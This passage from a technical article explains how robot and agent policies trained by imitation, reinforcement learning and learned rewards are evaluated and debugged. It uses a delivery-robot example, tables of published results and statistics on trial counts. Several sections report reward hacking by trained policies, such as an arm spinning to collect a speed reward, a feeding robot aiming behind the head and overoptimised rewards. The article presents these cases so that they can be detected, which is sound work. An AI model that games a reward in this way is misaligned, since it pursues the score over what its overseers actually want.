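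The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model. The middle columns give scores on the hard tasks before training and after reinforcement learning on the easy tasks alone. For the last column, the researchers trained the model on all the tasks in one environment and tested it in the other four.

| Training environment | Hard tasks, before | Hard tasks, after training on easy ones | Average change in the other environments |
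|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | −3.23 |

Training on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones in the same environment, although much less in SearchQA. Training on easy tasks before hard ones usually gave the best results. Transfer to other environments was much weaker. Averaged over the five training environments, the model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in others.

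Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Training on search questions raised the web shop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model had learned to write better queries and pick out the relevant facts. Training in the grid world lowered the same score to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had learned to rely on that list.

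Further training in a second environment generally worked well. A model trained on the web shop and then on the crafting game scored 82.5 on the crafting game, compared with 80.9 for one trained only on that game, and its web shop score barely changed. Training on all five environments in turn did about as well as mixing them from the start. An owner who wants the robot to work in several buildings should therefore let it practise in several, and doesn't need to restart training for each new one.

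These comparisons are with the untrained model, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning transfers better than copying would have.

Longer tasks also make training less reliable. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so a good early search gets a negative advantage if the model later misreads the result. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Outcomes to Actions* that such training becomes unstable as the number of turns grows, and that reward sometimes collapses suddenly. GRPO compares the outcome with the average chance of success at the start, but that chance may have changed a lot by the tenth turn. PPO re-estimates it at each step, which makes training steadier but slower.

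### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Robots face the same problems but can make far fewer attempts. The best-known recent example is π*0.6, a robot model that Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025. The company trained it with RECAP, the combination of cloning and offline reinforcement learning described in the section on logged rewards.

RECAP addresses the main weakness of corrections because its value function also rates the robot's own attempts, so the robot's poor actions before a human takes over become examples of what to avoid.

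Physical Intelligence tested the model on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso with a professional machine. The company reports that RECAP more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Fewer failures can explain only part of the increase in completions. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, for example, completions would rise by an eighth at the same speed, and the robot would still have to work almost 80% faster to double its output. Cloning imitates slow demonstrations as readily as quick ones, whereas a reward that counts time favours the quick ones.

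The delivery robot's owner could feasibly run this much practice. Wagenmaker and colleagues gave each simulated clone 2,000 practice attempts, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes per drive. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would make that many attempts in 20 working days, and a sensor at the desk could record which ones succeeded. An operator would have to stay nearby at first, because the robot needs to try new ways through the door and will sometimes hit the frame.

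## Testing the trained policy and finding the faulty signal

Once the delivery robot has practiced for a few weeks, its owner may have to choose among a dozen trained policies. A sensor at the desk can count parcels, but the owner also wants a robot that doesn't scrape door frames or startle visitors, and nobody has a formula for that. The owner has to choose using other measures, all of which are incomplete.

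| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | Whether the clone predicts the operators' commands | Situations that only the clone's own mistakes lead to |
| Accuracy on held-out preferences | Whether the reward model fits clips like those people judged | Behaviour that appears only after training on the reward |
| The learned reward | Whether training raises the number it aims at | Whether a higher number still means better driving |
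| Value estimated from the log | Roughly how good a policy is before it drives | Policies that leave the log, and many long tasks |
| Trial runs | How often the policy succeeds from the tested starting points | Rare failures, and qualities that no sensor records |
| Judgements by new people | Whether people like the behaviour | Anything the clips don't show |

The judges should be new because a reward model can learn its raters' quirks, and the same raters would then approve of the resulting policy. If new people prefer the latest policy in 60 of 100 pairs of drives, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 69%, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Similarly, a hundred trial drives without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

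### Low error on a robot that never moves

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested whether a policy's error on held-out demonstrations, the easiest measure to obtain, predicts how well it drops a ball in a basket with a low-cost robot arm. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their error on 25 others, and ran them 930 times.

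More demonstrations brought lower error and more successes. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations it had no clear relation to success. Between kinds of policy it pointed the wrong way. The kind with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. (It also had the easiest test, since it had to predict only the next 24 steps and another kind had to predict 100.)

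In 96% of the diffusion policy's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The operators always moved the arm, so no held-out demonstration could contain this failure. Many recordings began with idle seconds, and when Cowling cut those from the training data, successes by matched policies rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

Held-out error was a better guide to success among attempts in which the arm moved. Two of the other policies had almost equal errors but succeeded in 38% and 73% of all attempts. When only attempts in which the arm moved were counted, the rates were 71% and 73%.

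Action error is also separate from training loss. A diffusion policy's loss measures how well the network removes artificial noise from a demonstration. On held-out data, that loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. An engineer who stopped training when the loss began to rise would have kept the earliest saved version.

### Cues that only accompany the right action

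A clone can predict demonstrations well while relying on the wrong cue. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from recordings where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may find the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem of copying.

The robot's own last command is a common false cue. Suppose the policy receives it as an input, and operators change their command in only 5% of steps. A policy that always repeats the last command will then be right 95% of the time on held-out drives, but in use, a robot that starts from a standstill will repeat "stop" forever. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Cowling's motionless arm failed in the same way.

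More recordings don't help if they all contain the same coincidence. The owner has to change one part of it without the other, for example by moving only the bowl, or by giving the policy the same picture with a different previous command. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) systematically changes the starting state to find confusing inputs, then hides them from the policy. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked while demonstrating the task.

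The simplest fix for the delivery robot is to remove the last command from the input. This can hurt performance on tasks that need memory, such as the hammer task of Mandlekar and colleagues. Trial runs with and without the last command can show which works better.

### Reward models that pass their test

Reward models learn false cues too. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks with known true rewards. They mixed random actions into an expert's behaviour to get 324 attempts of varying quality, and a program labelled all 52,326 possible pairs by their true return. Because the pairs reused the same attempts, they were less varied than 52,326 independent pairs would be. The researchers then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true one. The success rates are averages over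 three runs.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the reward model gave a little reward for speed, which the policy received at every step by spinning. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score positions further back more highly, so the robot carried the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

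Tien and colleagues also used each learned reward to score both policies, which shows whether the reward or the reinforcement learning was at fault. In the reaching task, the spinning arm scored 45.0 and the successful policy 3.4, so the reward was wrong. If the successful policy had scored higher, the fault would have been in the reinforcement learning, which failed to find that behaviour. The robot's owner can run the same check by scoring a good operator's drive and one of the robot's bad drives.

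Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. Missing inputs did as much damage as irrelevant ones. When the reward model in the feeding task received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant information. Errors in the labels also lowered the policies' performance, even though the reward model's accuracy on new pairs stayed high.

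### How far to optimise a learned reward

Reward hacking can also set in without an obvious false cue. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of these served to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With reinforcement learning, it followed

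$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})},$$

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Take a = 1 and b = 0.4 for illustration. The gold score is 1.4 at a KL divergence of 4 and peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is about 20. At 100 it has dropped to 0.8, and at about 150 all the gain is gone. The learned reward can keep rising the whole way.

In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the curve either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to direct preference methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

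Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence, σ the spread of quality among answers and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 1,440 comparisons and a p of 10%, the logarithm is about 5.7, and a policy that moves further than that from its starting point can't raise the bound.

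Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises that square root by only 41%. The labels again came from a gold model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the rule is untested on human raters and robots.

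Which comparisons the owner collects may therefore matter more than how many. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) simulated reward models that were wrong only about the best answers. The policy looked acceptable near its starting point, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away. The owner therefore has a reason to use later comparisons on pairs of good drives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which also used a gold model, found that repeating the cycle of reward modelling and policy training reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

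The owner has no gold score to plot, but can instead save the policy at intervals and ask people to compare each saved version with the starting clone. When the win rate stops rising, further training on that reward is probably harmful.

### When success and a new failure rise together

Checking the success rate alone isn't always enough to find a faulty reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using a reward from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the arm opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training instead on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left the share of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

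Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures achieved little, so they were easy to give low scores. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains the result, because it multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(r/β). Suppose the delivery robot's clone reaches the right desk in 20% of drives, a neighbouring desk in 15% and no desk in 65%, and the reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the shares become 40%, 27% and 32%. Drives that reach no desk fall by about half, while right deliveries double and wrong ones nearly double, even though the reward model scores the right desk above the neighbouring one.

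Training makes an outcome more common if its reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. The owner can check for this before training by grouping the clone's drives by outcome and averaging the reward in each group. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of a block-stacking task would go wrong. In that arrangement, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it eliminated them.

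They also tested the drawer policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row:

| Policy | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The correction redraws the images so that every object not mentioned in the instruction is back in its original place. It then scores the images again, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward.

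### Estimating a policy's value from the log

Off-policy evaluation uses drives recorded under other policies to estimate how well a policy would perform. It needs less coverage than training. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the log only has to cover the path of the policy being tested, not the path of the best policy.

One family of methods reweights the recorded returns. If the new policy is twice as likely as the operators to produce a recorded drive, that drive counts double. The ratio for a drive is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences compound. If the policy is 1% more likely than the operators to give each command in a 600-step drive, that drive's weight grows by a factor of about 390. A handful of drives can therefore determine the estimate. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019)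 found that long horizons were the main reason for poor estimates.

The owner can use such estimates to discard policies that look dangerous, provided the interval around the estimate is narrow. Trial runs are a better basis for the final choice when they are feasible.

### How the number of trials reverses the winner

Trial runs are also used for tuning, which makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. Offline reinforcement learning has more settings than cloning, and most combinations work badly. Suppose every cloned policy delivers 70% of parcels, while a fifth of the policies from offline reinforcement learning deliver 90% and the rest deliver 50%. An owner who can test only one policy should expect 58% from offline reinforcement learning. Testing three and keeping the best gives about 70% on average, and testing four gives 74%. Cloning is therefore better if the owner can run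 one or two trials, about the same with three, and worse with four.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, found this pattern in published results. The table shows the score an engineer can expect on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, after picking policies at random and keeping the best.

| Policies tried | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
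| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 |

A paper that reported only the best result for each method would show CQL 30% ahead. But that would compare the best of 30 settings for CQL with the best of three for cloning. An owner who can test only three policies would do slightly better with cloning.

Even this method assumes that a trial shows how good a policy is. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) instead counts single attempts, each of which gives a noisy result. Its procedure fixes each method's range of settings in advance and gives more attempts to policies that look promising or have had few so far. It then reports the chosen policy's true performance after each number of attempts.

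Noise also inflates the score of the policy that tests best. If 30 policies all deliver 70% of parcels and each gets 20 test drives, the best will appear to deliver about 89%. The owner therefore needs new test drives to measure the chosen policy.

### Telling 70% from 80%

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robot researchers typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting. Suppose one policy's true delivery rate is 70% of parcels and another's is 80%, and each happens to score exactly its true rate in testing. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

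| Drives per policy | 95% interval at 70% | 95% interval at 80% | Chance that the worse policy scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40–89% | 49–94% | 22% |
| 20 | 48–85% | 58–92% | 18% |
| 50 | 56–81% | 67–89% | 10% |
| 100 | 60–78% | 71–87% | 4% |
| 300 | 65–75% | 75–84% | 0.2% |

With 100 drives each, a standard test would detect the difference only about 37% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the required number per policy is

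$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 294,$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. At two minutes per drive, testing both policies takes nearly 20 hours. Telling 60% from 70% takes even more, about 356 trials per policy according to *Physical AI* (2026), because results vary more near 50%.

The owner can reduce this number by starting both policies from the same places. If only the better policy succeeds in 15% of the starts and only the worse one succeeds in 5%, about 155 starts are enough. Scoring how far each drive got also helps. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case where it took 80 trials to establish a gap when each was scored as a success or failure, but 18 with a graded score.

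Adding drives until the difference looks convincing makes a false alarm more likely. Checking an ordinary significance test at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first positive result, raises the risk from 5% to about 14%. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test that allows repeated checks, and it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

### A fair comparison of signals

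To find out which signal helped, the owner has to give each one the same human time. Starting from the same old log, ten hours could buy any of these, at the times assumed earlier:

| Run | Use of the ten hours |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 300 new drives, then cloning |
| Rewards alone | 300 new drives with the sensor's rewards, then offline reinforcement learning |
| Preferences alone | 1,440 comparisons of clips from the old log |
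| Combined | 150 new drives and 720 comparisons |

A combined run with all 300 drives and all 1,440 comparisons would use 20 hours of work but be compared with runs that used ten. The preference run also needs its constant-reward control. Each method should get the same number of settings and trial drives for tuning, say eight settings with ten drives each, and the final test should use different starting points from the tuning drives.

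Several training runs per method are necessary because the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its data, can matter a great deal. Four of Cowling's policies differed only in their seed, and they set off in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts, with almost identical held-out error. If the true success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation s, then k runs with n drives each give an average with a standard error of

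$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}.$$

If s is 10 percentage points and p is 80%, testing one policy on 300 drives leaves an error of 10 points. Testing five policies on 60 drives each halves that error, but reliably detecting a ten-point gap between two methods would still take about 20 training runs of each. Choosing between two finished policies takes much less work, because only the drives are uncertain. Most owners only need to make that choice, but the result is limited evidence about the signals.

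Results from changed starting states belong in a separate column, because changing the starting states can reverse the ranking of the methods, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' grid worlds. The number of doors tested limits the evidence for claims about new doors, so 300 drives through three doors can't show how the robot will handle a fourth.

### Tracing a fault to its signal

When a policy performs poorly, its owner can often find the cause by running a few test drives or rescoring old ones before paying for more labels.

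| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error is low, but the robot never sets off | The clone repeats its last command, or the recordings begin with idle time | Change the last command in the input and keep the picture | Trim the idle time; remove the last command from the input |
| The clone fails when something irrelevant moves | A cue that only accompanied the right action | Move that object and nothing else | Vary it in new demonstrations, or mask it |
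| The reward model is accurate on held-out pairs, but the policy is poor | A false cue or a missing input in the reward model | Check whether it scores the bad drive above a good operator's | Change the inputs; collect comparisons on the new behaviour |
| The reward model prefers the operator's drive, but the policy doesn't learn to drive that way | The training algorithm | Train the same algorithm on the sensor's reward | Retune, or start from a better clone |
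| The learned reward rises while people's approval falls | Too much optimisation | Have people compare saved versions of the policy | Return to the best version and update the reward model |
| Success rises along with one kind of failure | The reward model overrates that failure | Average the reward by outcome on the clone's drives | Correct the score for that outcome and retrain |
| Preferences do no better than a constant reward | Pessimism and the log produced the gain | Shuffle the answers and retrain | Ask about more informative pairs |
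| The best method changes with the amount of tuning | Unequal trial budgets | Plot the expected best score against the number of trials | Compare at the number the owner can afford |
| The robot drives well only from the usual entrance | Poor coverage | Score each starting point separately | Add demonstrations or practice from the weak ones |
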